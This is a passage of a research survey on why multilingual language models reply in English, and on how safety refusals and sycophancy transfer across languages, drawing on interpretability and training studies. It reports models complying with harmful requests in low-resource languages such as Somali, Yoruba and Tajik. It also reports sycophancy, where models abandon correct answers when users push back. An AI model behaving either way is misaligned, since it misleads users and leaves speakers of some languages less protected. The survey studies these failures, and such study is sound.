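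There is not even indirect evidence on whether models switch to English when they correct a fact or disagree with the user. Studies of multilingual accuracy measure whether the answer is right, and the safety studies use requests that a model should decline. A model that tells a French speaker that a historical date is wrong might do so in French every time, or it might switch to English half the time.

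Models also switch to English where the premise does not predict it, such as when agents narrate routine steps or reasoning models answer hard problems. To support the premise, switches to English would have to be more common in refusals than in these other cases.

### A test with matched prompts

For each language l, the relevant quantity is

D(l) = P(English reply | model refuses, l) − P(English reply | model complies, l).

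If D is close to zero, the model switches about as often when it helps as when it refuses, so refusals play no special role. A large positive D supports the premise for refusals. For gpt-oss-20b in German, the first probability is probably close to 1, but the published results don't give the second.

The two groups of prompts must differ only in the model's decision. Harmful requests may be longer than ordinary ones, or contain more English. Suppose a model replies to 1,000 plain German prompts and 1,000 German prompts full of English computing terms, and refuses the second kind more often.

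| Kind of prompt (invented numbers) | Refusals | English refusals | Compliant replies | English compliant replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain German | 200 | 30 (15%) | 800 | 40 (5%) | 10 points |
| German with English computing terms | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 10 points |
| Both together | 1,000 | 510 (51%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 37 points |

Within each kind of prompt, refusing raises the rate of English replies by 10 percentage points. The increase appears to be 37 points when all prompts are combined, because most refusals are replies to prompts that would often get an English reply anyway.

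Refusals are best compared with other replies to the same prompt. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent each request three times and found that models sometimes refused it and sometimes complied. They attribute 27% of the variation to chance in sampling. A researcher could therefore send each borderline prompt 50 times, keep the prompts that produce both outcomes, and compare the language of the refusals with that of the other replies.

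Harmless prompts that sound dangerous suit this well, because models are often inconsistent about refusing them and the compliant replies do no harm. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) used 200 such prompts per topic in French and German. Llama 3.1 8B refused 13% of the German prompts about violence, and 54% when the researchers added a mention of a supreme court to the start of each one. Adding the same German prefix to every prompt would give a researcher more refusals to study without making the requests more harmful.

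Tests in low-resource languages need many more prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 7 of the 100 Somali prompts in *SomaliBench Eval*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 of those 7 refusals and 10 of the 93 other replies were in English. D would be about 61 points (71.4% − 10.8%), but a rough 95% confidence interval would run from 27 to 95 points.

When sorting the replies, the researcher would also need separate categories for garbled text, content-filter notices and claims that the model can't read the language. They would have to check each reply in full, because the automated judge in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* missed Farsi refusals that did not come at the beginning.

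The same design would work for corrections. One German prompt could ask for a paragraph on how Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity, and its partner could ask the same about the photoelectric effect. Only the first contains a mistake, since he won the prize mainly for the photoelectric effect. To test disagreement, the user could state a false opinion in one prompt and a true one in the other. For hedges, the researcher would have to compare the language of the hedging sentences with that of the rest of the reply, because a model may answer a medical question in German and add one English sentence advising the user to see a doctor.

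## Where in the model the switch to English happens

The fourth premise is that English post-training explains the switching better than other causes do. Three of these other causes concern what happens inside a model as it produces each token. English-heavy pretraining may leave the model working in something close to English, which it turns into the user's language only at the end. This can explain whole English replies, but it may be part of how post-training has its effect, not an alternative to it. The sampling program may also pick an unlikely token by accident, or the tokens of less common languages may have had too little training to compete with English ones. These two causes explain stray words better than whole English replies.

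### How researchers read a model's layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B has 32 of them and Llama 2 70B has 80. At each token position, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state, and each layer adds its own contribution to the list. After the last layer, the model calculates the scores of all possible next tokens as

scores = U × h,

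where h is the hidden state and U, the unembedding matrix, has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

Because h has the same number of entries after every layer, a researcher can multiply it by U after an earlier layer, such as layer 50 of 80, and see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. Researchers call this the logit lens. A refinement, the tuned lens, first adjusts h with a correction learned separately for each layer, so that the early result matches the final output as closely as possible.

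Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose pretraining text was 89.7% English. One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower) with its translation left blank. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could read off both probabilities. In the 70B model, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers. The English word also became likely first when the model had to fill in a missing word in Chinese, which involves no translation.

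In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar extended the method to longer texts. They had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Google's Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, a Cohere model trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for small grammatical words. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but the grammatical word "du" did not.

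The logit lens is only a way to observe a model, so Schut and colleagues also intervened. They took the difference between a model's hidden states for example sentences about a topic and for other sentences, then added it to the hidden state while the model was writing. This pushed the text toward the topic, most effectively when the example sentences were in English, even if the model was writing in another language. In another test, they blended the hidden states for the same question in German and English, and Llama 3.1 70B was most likely to answer the blend in English.

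These results suggest a simple explanation of the switching that doesn't depend on post-training. If a model's hidden states are close to English until the last few layers, the model will output English whenever those layers fail to convert them into the user's language. The explanation could also cover switches into Chinese, since models with a different mix of pretraining text may have a different internal default language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) was an early study of that question, using the same tools on models trained to handle Japanese.

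### English words or shared concepts?

Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers of Llama 2 as representing concepts, and stop short of saying that the model works in English. They think the concept of a flower lies closer to the word "flower" than to its Chinese equivalent because the model has seen so much English. They also measured how much of the hidden state affects the token scores, compared with what one would expect for a typical token. The figure was about 20% until layer 70 and rose to about 30% in the last ten layers, so the logit lens doesn't show most of what the middle layers hold.

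In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama 2 7B with two translation prompts. The first asked for an Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second asked for a Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the end of the first prompt, after a given layer, to the same place in the second. When they did this in the first dozen layers, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. In layers 12 to 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and in later layers "book" in Italian. The output language was evidently set by about layer 12, before the word was.

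They then replaced the hidden states for a word with an average taken from prompts in five languages, none of them English. The model translated the averaged concept better than one taken from a single prompt. If each language had a separate store of meanings, averaging should have blurred the concept, so this result is strong evidence against separate stores. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model works in English internally, because a model that converted every word into an English-like code would produce the same result.

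How English the middle layers look also depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares several methods of reading the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. One method doesn't use the unembedding matrix. It records where each language's hidden states tend to lie, then identifies which language's region a new state falls into. The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than this method did, while the tuned lens favored the language of the prompt. The researchers couldn't determine which reading was right because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

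For the fourth premise, their most useful comparison is between base models and instruction-tuned versions. They expected tuning to make the hidden states more English, since instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data, but found little systematic change. The English-like middle layers, whatever they represent, therefore seem to come from pretraining, so they can't by themselves explain why Llama 2 and Llama 3 began answering in English only after post-training. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B is further evidence that these layers aren't a sufficient explanation. It almost always kept to the user's language on ordinary prompts, although Schut and colleagues found that more than half of the model's Mandarin words went through English.

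Bayazit and colleagues took their measurements on open-ended text from the middle of the prompt. This weakens the comparison, because a habit of answering in English would matter most at the start of the reply, and their test could have missed a change there.

### The first wrong token

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) gave the monolingual prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark to the assistant version of Llama 3 8B. In each failed reply, they located the confusion point, where the language switches. They replaced the token there with the one that a second version of the model, tuned on multilingual conversations, produced for the same prompt. The original model then continued from the new token. The table gives line-level pass rates in percent.

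| Version of Llama 3 8B | Average of 15 languages | Arabic | German | Hindi | Korean | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.5 | 33.0 | 19.0 | 8.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Original, one token replaced | 68.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 37.0 | 45.0 | 78.6 |
| Multilingual tuning | 96.8 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Changing a single token repaired about half of the failures (32.4 of 63.5 points). In the original model, only 39.9% of lines were in the right language, barely more than the 36.5% of replies that passed. Most failed replies must therefore have been in the wrong language nearly throughout, so the replaced token was usually at or near the beginning. A German opening is often enough to keep a reply in German, much as an opening sentence in the user's language kept reasoning models from switching. But the other half of the failures returned to the wrong language later, and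 in Hindi 63% of replies still failed, so the first token can't be the whole explanation.

Nie and colleagues then used the tuned lens to examine the model's layers at the positions just before each confusion point. For Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, they compared these positions with ones in correct replies. In the early and middle layers, the top ten predicted tokens were mostly English in both groups. In the last few layers, tokens in the user's language overtook the English ones in the correct replies, but English tokens stayed ahead at the positions before confusion points.

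The researchers sorted the replies by the language the model produced, so the two groups had to differ by the final layer. It is more informative that they looked alike until shortly before it. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because its corrections imitate the final output and could hide English in the middle layers. Nie and colleagues found many English tokens there even with the tuned lens, which makes their result more convincing.

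The fault may still begin before the last layers. Dumas and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B had its output language in place about a third of the way through its layers. A model could fail at that stage to register that it should answer in Arabic, and its ten likeliest tokens might not show this until the end. But their prompts named the output language, whereas most users only imply it. Dumas and colleagues also note that other researchers studying how models recall facts found that the concept came before the language.

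The layer at which the switch happens may also differ between models. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* applied the logit lens to the first token of each model's reasoning. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar readings until the last few layers, where Swallow turned to English and CAT-Thinking turned away from it. Qwen3 turned to English earlier than either.

### Switching off a hundred neurons

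Each layer of Llama 3 8B contains 14,336 units called feed-forward neurons, or about 459,000 in the whole model. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Nie and colleagues scored a neuron's importance for a token w as

importance = log P(w with the neuron's contribution) − log P(w without it).

At each confusion point, the 300 neurons that most raised the probability of the wrong-language token were heavily concentrated in the final layers.

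To test whether such neurons cause the switching, the researchers chose 100 of them for each language, set their activity to zero and reran the benchmark. They tried three ways of choosing the neurons. The table gives the share of lines in the right language, a more lenient measure than the line-level pass rate.

| Neurons switched off | Average of 14 languages | Arabic | German | Japanese | Korean |
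|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 33.4 | 23.0 | 17.4 | 23.5 |
| Most often among the top 300 | 35.8 | 31.8 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 23.1 |
| Highest total importance | 67.1 | 77.0 | 40.3 | 53.5 | 33.3 |
| Largest drop in importance after multilingual tuning | 77.8 | 85.5 | 80.8 | 50.0 | 40.3 |

Switching off the neurons that appeared most often at confusion points had no effect, so appearing there often doesn't show that a neuron causes the confusion. The best method compared the original model with the multilingual version and picked the neurons whose importance had fallen most. About 0.02% of the model's neurons were responsible for much of the problem. When the researchers selected neurons on one collection of prompts and tested them on another, the share of correct lines still rose from 39.9% to 74.3%.

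The edited model came within five points of the multilingual version only in Portuguese, Chinese and Italian, so the figures don't support Nie and colleagues' claim that the edit matches multilingual tuning for most languages. In Korean, the edited model wrote 40.3% of its lines in the right language, compared with 100% for the multilingual version. Multilingual tuning must change something besides these neurons, or change more of them.

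Other research also finds controls for the output language in the late layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which researchers intervened on features in these layers, which are patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning. They could suppress one language and make the model respond in another, whatever the language of the prompt. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) cites a finding that languages have about equal numbers of language-specific neurons, except English, which has significantly fewer. That would fit a model that needs dedicated neurons to produce German but produces English by default. However, the paper's answer to its title question is "everywhere", so it would be wrong to picture a single language switch at the end of the model.

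### Accidents in sampling

The second rival explanation is that sampling can cause the switch without any internal preference for English. A model may rank a word in the user's language first, but the sampling program may still pick a lower-ranked English word.

Marchisio and colleagues looked for signs of this in Command R's replies to 15 Chinese prompts, generated at a temperature of 0.7. Five replies contained English, with nine confusion points in all. At every position, the researchers counted the tokens in the nucleus, the set from which the program samples, and calculated the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each candidate. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The nucleus held an average of 3.56 tokens at the nine confusion points and 1.61 at the other 1,491 positions. Average entropy was 1.228 at the confusion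 points and 0.356 elsewhere. At one confusion point, the English word "called" was only the third most likely candidate, but it had a 22.1% chance of being selected.

So this model tended to switch where it had several plausible ways to continue. But the sample is tiny, with nine confusion points from one model in one language. The nine nuclei held 32 tokens in total, and one or two large nuclei could account for much of the difference. Some difference was also inevitable, because a word that isn't the top candidate can only be sampled if the nucleus holds at least two tokens.

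The chance of a switch depends heavily on the sampling settings. In the earlier example of "the quick brown", "fox" has a score of 0.75 and the Chinese word for fox has a score of −0.20. At a temperature of 2, the Chinese word is in the nucleus and has a 20.5% chance of being chosen. At 0.5, "fox", "dog" and "cube" together reach 84.7%, which passes the threshold without the Chinese word, so its chance is zero. At a temperature of 1, lowering the threshold from 75% to 70% also excludes it.

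Lowering the temperature prevents a switch only when the word in the right language already has the higher score. If the two scores were swapped, so that the Chinese word had 0.75 and "fox" had −0.20, the Chinese word would have a 41.8% chance at a temperature of 1. At 0.3, it would reach the threshold alone, and the program would always pick it.

The model often switches language because it ranks a token in the wrong language highest, not because random sampling happens to pick an unlikely one. *Language Confusion Gate* examined Qwen3-8B on translations chosen to provoke confusion, at positions where the tokens available for sampling included one from another language. At 56.74% of these positions, the most likely token was in the wrong language, so always picking the most likely token would still have caused a switch. A token in the right language was among the top three at 99.29% of the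 positions, so the model nearly always had a suitable alternative but gave it too little probability. Random sampling could still explain many of the remaining cases.

Randomness in sampling mainly adds stray words. When Marchisio and colleagues raised Command R's temperature from 0 to 1, its word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% to 86.5% (from 95.9% to 74.7% in Chinese), while its line-level pass rate fell only from 98.8% to 96.8%. Randomness can occasionally cause longer switches too, since a stray word may lead the model to continue in English. Three of the 15 Chinese replies contained a line in the wrong language.

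When gpt-oss-20b refuses German requests, nearly all of its refusals start in English. If English openings had a 5% probability in each reply, only about five refusals in a hundred would start that way. The model must therefore give English openings a probability close to 100%, which means the switch comes from the model's probabilities and not from chance in sampling.

### Under-trained tokens

When the nucleus is large, the model has no strong candidate in the user's language. Marchisio and colleagues suspect this is because some non-English tokens are rare in pretraining text and therefore under-trained. The model may then score these tokens unreliably and produce a common English word instead. The researchers suggest this explanation only for stray words and leave it for others to test.

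*Language Confusion Gate* provides some evidence, based on the unembedding matrix. The score of a token is the product of three quantities:

score = length of h × length of the token's row in U × cosine of the angle between them.

The length of h is the same for all candidates. The cosine measures how well a token fits the context, but a token with a longer row gets a higher score for the same fit. Suppose h has length 10, an English token has row length 1.2 and cosine 0.5, and a Thai token has row length 0.9 and cosine 0.6. The Thai token fits better, but it scores 5.4 and the English token scores 6.0. At a temperature of 1, the English token is nearly twice as likely.

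The study took the 5% of tokens with the longest rows in each model. The next table shows the percentage of each group's tokens that were in that 5%. If row length were unrelated to language, every figure would be about 5%.

| Model | Latin alphabet | Other scripts | Chinese and Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 7.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.04 | 2.40 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.95 | 1.34 | 4.38 |
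| Qwen3-8B | 4.61 | 0.14 | 10.74 |

Tokens in scripts such as Arabic, Hebrew and Thai are at a disadvantage in all four models. At one confusion point in Qwen3-8B, dividing each score by the length of the token's row removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. The large share of Chinese and Japanese tokens in Qwen3-8B may also help explain why Chinese characters appear in its answers.

According to the paper, row length can explain only some of the errors. It can't account for confusion between English and Chinese, whose tokens both have long rows, or between two languages whose tokens both have short ones. The study also doesn't show whether row length explains English replies to German or Spanish prompts, because it puts English, German and Spanish in one group.

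Another reason to doubt that under-training explains replies entirely in English is that a German refusal typically opens with "Ich", a word so common that any model able to write German has seen it often enough. gpt-oss-20b also stayed in the user's language less often in high-resource European languages than in lower-resource ones, the opposite of what we would expect from under-training. The explanation is more plausible for a language such as Yoruba, where even common words may be scarce in the training text.

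### Competing causes or parts of a mechanism

Sampling accidents and under-trained tokens can both put a stray English word in a Korean sentence, whatever language the post-training data was in. Post-training can also contribute, since English preference tuning made stray words more common in Command R. But a stray word alone is poor evidence that English post-training is at fault.

English-heavy pretraining and post-training can both contribute to the same switch. Pretraining may explain why a failure produces English rather than Portuguese, while post-training determines how often the failure occurs. The two tuned versions of Llama 3 8B share the same pretraining, but one passed on 36.5% of prompts and the other on 96.8%. English-like internal processing is evidently not enough to cause frequent switching, and the right post-training can largely prevent it.

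An internal default to English may still make a model more vulnerable to switching. English-only tuning did much less damage to Command R than Meta's post-training did to Llama 2 and Llama 3, possibly because pretraining left the models with different internal defaults. To test this, researchers would have to give the same English-only tuning to models pretrained on different mixtures of languages. The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero suggests that pretraining can also cause some language mixing without instruction tuning.

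Nie and colleagues showed that multilingual tuning makes certain neurons in the late layers less important, but their experiments leave a similar gap because they tested only assistant versions of Llama. If those neurons have little effect in the base model and much more after Meta's tuning, then English-centric post-training works at least partly by strengthening them. If they are just as important in the base model, it must have some other way of staying in German, which the tuning disrupted.

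These experiments also used ordinary prompts, so they don't show where the switch happens in a refusal. Researchers could apply the logit lens to gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are public, at the first token of its reply to a harmful German request. If "Ich" is likely in the late layers and "I'm" becomes more likely only at the end, the switch happens in the same way as in Llama 3 8B's ordinary replies. If no German opening ever becomes likely, the model has probably learned the English sentence as part of refusing.

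## What carries over when a behavior is learned in English

When gpt-oss-20b refuses a harmful German request in English, most of the behavior has carried over to German. The model recognizes the harm and declines, and only the language of its reply is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B fails more dangerously in Somali, where it rarely refuses harmful requests. To compare such failures, we can divide a learned behavior into three parts: recognizing the situation, deciding how to respond, and putting the response into words.

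### Recognizing, deciding and wording

The probability that someone who makes a harmful request in language l gets a refusal in l is roughly

P(refusal in l) = P(recognize) × P(decline | recognize) × P(wording in l | decline).

For gpt-oss-20b in German, the probabilities of recognizing and declining are both close to 1, but the probability of German wording is below 0.01, so the product of the three is also below 0.01.

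Factual questions illustrate the other two failures. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) tested three models in six languages on 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer 56% of the time in English and 37% of the time in Japanese. The model is therefore less likely to correct a user who holds one of these misconceptions and writes in Japanese, even if it readily contradicts users when it detects a mistake.

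The researchers then challenged each answer, for example by telling the model that most people disagreed. Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese. Both figures cover only questions it had first answered correctly, so the difference lay in how often it gave in when challenged. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

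With refusals, it is harder to tell whether a model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and complied anyway. *English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by varying the languages of the request and the answer separately. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for three low-resource languages: Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

| Language of the request | Language of the answer | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek LLM 7B |
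|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Same as the request | 18.8 | 28.0 |
| English | Low-resource | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| Low-resource | English | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Both models rarely complied with requests in these languages when they had to answer in English, so they could evidently recognize most of the harm. Putting the request in English helped much less, even though that should make the harm easiest to recognize. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack training in refusing in low-resource languages.

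This comparison has two limitations. The instruction to answer in English may have led the models to process the request in English too, which would also help with recognition. The comparison also excludes every request where a model ignored one of the language instructions, so it leaves out English refusals to Swahili requests. That could have inflated the 18.8% for Llama 3, but the rate for all low-resource requests was higher, at 25.1%.

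If Zhang and colleagues are right, the language of the answer affects whether the model refuses, and the three parts don't always happen in order. A model about to write in Swahili is less likely to refuse than one about to write in English. For some Swahili speakers, then, the model may refuse reliably only when it answers in English.

### How refusals look inside the model

Researchers have also looked in models' hidden states for the recognition of harm and the decision to refuse. For each of 14 languages, Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gives a direction from harmless requests toward those the model refuses. These directions are roughly parallel across languages, even though Thai and English requests, for example, may lie in different regions of the hidden-state space.

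The parallel directions suggest that refusals, when they occur, have a common form across languages. But the researchers had first removed harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, so the finding doesn't show that the model refuses equally often in every language.

Wang and colleagues also measured how clearly harmful and harmless requests separate, using the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance to the other requests in its own group and b its average distance to the requests in the other group. The score is

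s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all requests. It is close to 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table compares these scores with the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Model and measure | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
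| Llama 3.1 8B, complied | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, silhouette score | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B, complied | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 56.6 |

Llama separates harmful from harmless requests much less clearly in German than in English, and Wang and colleagues consider such weaker separation a key reason why harmful requests get through more often in other languages. But the separation score predicts behavior poorly. Llama refuses harmful requests nearly as reliably in German as in English, and it complies with most of them in Yoruba, where the score is higher than in German. The researchers attribute the higher Yoruba score to the harmful requests lying close together, which raises the score even though they are not far from the harmless ones. They also note that they measured separation at the layer where the model's refusal appears, and that the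 model must recognize the harm before that layer, so the scores don't measure recognition alone.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the analysis on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The refusal direction in Belarusian was close to the English one, but the directions in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba were not. The separation was also much weaker, with a silhouette score of 0.05 in Bashkir, compared with 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.36 in English. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

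Ivanova measured the English refusal direction at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The Bashkir and English directions were more alike at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions were most alike at around layers 20 to 25. The model may therefore represent refusal similarly in these languages, but at different depths.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, come to a more negative conclusion from four African languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how much of the English refusal direction survives in another language as

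retained share = (r · d) / (r · r) × 100%,

where r is the direction in English and d the direction in the other language. The share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and often negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models have no universal representation of harm.

That conclusion may be too strong, because these figures all come from layer 16. If the refusal signal appears at different depths in different languages, as Ivanova found, measuring a single layer could miss it. Oppong and colleagues also studied hidden states without checking what the models replied.

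### Training in English and testing in other languages

Training experiments test transfer more directly. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to make models write less toxic text. Each of their 24,576 training examples paired a toxic continuation of an English text with a harmless one. They then gave the models the openings of texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table gives the percentage of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

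| Model | Before training | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

Li and colleagues traced the effect to neurons that respond to toxic prompts in many languages and make toxic words more likely in several of them. English training made these neurons less active, which reduced toxicity in the other languages too. Toxicity fell more in languages where the model could better match sentences with their English translations. In mGPT, it fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

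The researchers contrast this with earlier studies, in which training models to refuse carried over poorly. One possible reason is that the tasks differ. To write less toxic text, a model only has to make certain continuations less likely while writing in the same language. To refuse in Hindi, it has to produce a kind of reply it may never have seen in Hindi. The detoxification experiment also hardly tests the choice of language, because these models were continuing a text rather than answering a user.

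Safety training in English carries over in part to other languages. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili (2026) trained a small reasoning model on about 1,000 safety examples and tested it in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. On one benchmark, the average share of safe replies rose from 37.4% to 66.0% after training in English. It reached 80.5% when the training requests were translated, and 82.6% when the reasoning in the examples was translated as well. English-only training therefore achieved about 63% of the largest improvement, although the average includes English.

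The multilingual training often gave better results than English-only training, even on English requests. Al Sahili suggests that the model learned a more general procedure when it saw the same safety reasoning in several languages. Another possible explanation is that the translated sets contained more examples.

Refusing can also carry over to other languages when the training requests are all in English but the replies are in several languages. Zhang and colleagues took 50 harmful English requests, made ten versions of each by adding an instruction to answer in one of ten languages, and paired each version with a stock refusal in that language. They trained Llama 3 8B on these 500 examples and tested it on harmful requests written in the other languages. In the low-resource languages, such as Swahili, harmful replies fell from 25.1% to 0.1%, even though this training included no harmful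 requests written in those languages.

A model that refused everything would also pass such a test, so the researchers checked its accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions in five languages. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 47.0% to 44.2%. When they translated the training requests as well, it fell to 25.2%, which they attribute to the model learning to refuse regardless of the question.

#### How strongly a model prefers the safe answer

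Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured the decision in a way that doesn't require the model to write anything. They took a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request and calculated

reward gap = (1/n) log P(safe answer) − (1/m) log P(unsafe answer),

where n and m are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. A larger gap means a stronger preference for the safe answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests, translated from English by software.

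| Language | Reward gap | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55 |

An English gap of 1.58 means the tokens of the safe answer are on average about 4.9 times as probable as those of the unsafe one. In Swahili, they are only 1.05 times as probable, so the model has almost no preference. Awkward translations could explain some of the difference, because they make both answers less natural and the comparison noisier.

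A strong preference can also appear in languages other than English. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap was 1.87 in English and 1.81 in Chinese, but 0.20 in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues treat English and Chinese as this model's dominant languages. The strength of the preference seems to depend on which languages a model learned most from.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its gap in six other languages match the one in English, using 100 English examples and their translations. On a separate test, the share of harmful replies in Swahili fell from 37.8% to 10.8%. Ordinary DPO on the same examples only lowered it to 37.1%. The model's Swahili was evidently good enough for it to refuse much more often than it did before, so its original failures were not all due to weakness in the language.

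### When the decision depends on the language

The blog post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* describes a test in which two GPT-5.4 models and two Claude 4.6 models were asked to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society, with 20 samples per language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi and in no other language. The requests had the same intended meaning in each language, so Sonnet either interpreted the Hindi version differently or made a different decision about it.

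Twenty refusals out of 20 imply a true refusal rate of at least 86%, with 95% confidence. But this applies only to that translation. The samples repeated the same questions, so one oddly worded phrase could have caused all the refusals. Several independent translations would show whether Hindi itself was the cause.

The scores also varied with language. With Arabic prompts, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to religion. Their scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. The differences could come from pretraining, since Arabic and English texts tend to express different views on these topics, and English-heavy post-training may have failed to make the models' values uniform.

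Pokharel and Agrawal tested sycophancy more systematically. The table gives the percentage of questions about misconceptions that two models answered correctly, and the percentage of those correct answers that the models abandoned when challenged.

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct | Qwen 2.5 7B: abandoned | GPT-5.4 mini: correct | GPT-5.4 mini: abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70 | 64 | 79 | 26 |
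| French | 61 | 46 | 80 | 24 |
| Russian | 63 | 39 | 73 | 16 |
| Spanish | 65 | 30 | 77 | 19 |
| Chinese | 63 | 22 | 77 | 20 |
| Japanese | 60 | 10 | 76 | 23 |

Qwen was most accurate in English but also gave in to challenges most often in that language. We would expect this if post-training had taught it to agree with users mostly in English. Earlier research attributes sycophancy partly to training that rewards answers people like. Qwen may also have recognized the challenges less often in Japanese, which would explain part of the difference. GPT-5.4 mini gave in at similar rates in all six languages, so the behavior does not have to depend strongly on language.

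Other research finds more sycophancy outside English. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 38 languages. They paired each user opinion with two fixed replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and recorded which reply the model assigned a higher probability. Mistral 7B assigned the agreeing reply a higher probability 28.0% of the time in high-resource languages, 52.8% in low-resource ones, and 57.2% in five languages nearly absent from instruction data, such as Khmer and Lao.

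Most of the rates in the rarest languages are between 35% and 57%, and a model with no preference between two answers would choose each about half the time. So what Shah and colleagues describe as a collapse of safety training may be a loss of the preference for disagreeing that the models show in English, rather than a greater eagerness to agree. That would be consistent with the tiny reward gaps in Swahili and Bengali. It would also explain how Qwen 2.5 7B could give in less in Japanese than in English, yet favor agreement more often in rare languages than in common ones.

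### One shared behavior, or one tied to English?

These findings can be read in two ways. The shared-behavior reading is that a model learns one way of responding that applies in every language it understands, plus a habit of wording the response in English. The English-tied reading is that the model learns a response that depends partly on an English context, so it weakens or disappears in other languages. The table lists what each reading predicts.

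| | Shared behavior | English-tied behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | They make the same decisions in all the languages they know well | Their decisions can still differ between languages they know well |
| Low-resource languages | The model responds as it would in English whenever it understands the situation | The response is weaker even when the model understands the situation |
| New behaviors | English-only training works about equally well in other languages | English-only training works best in English |

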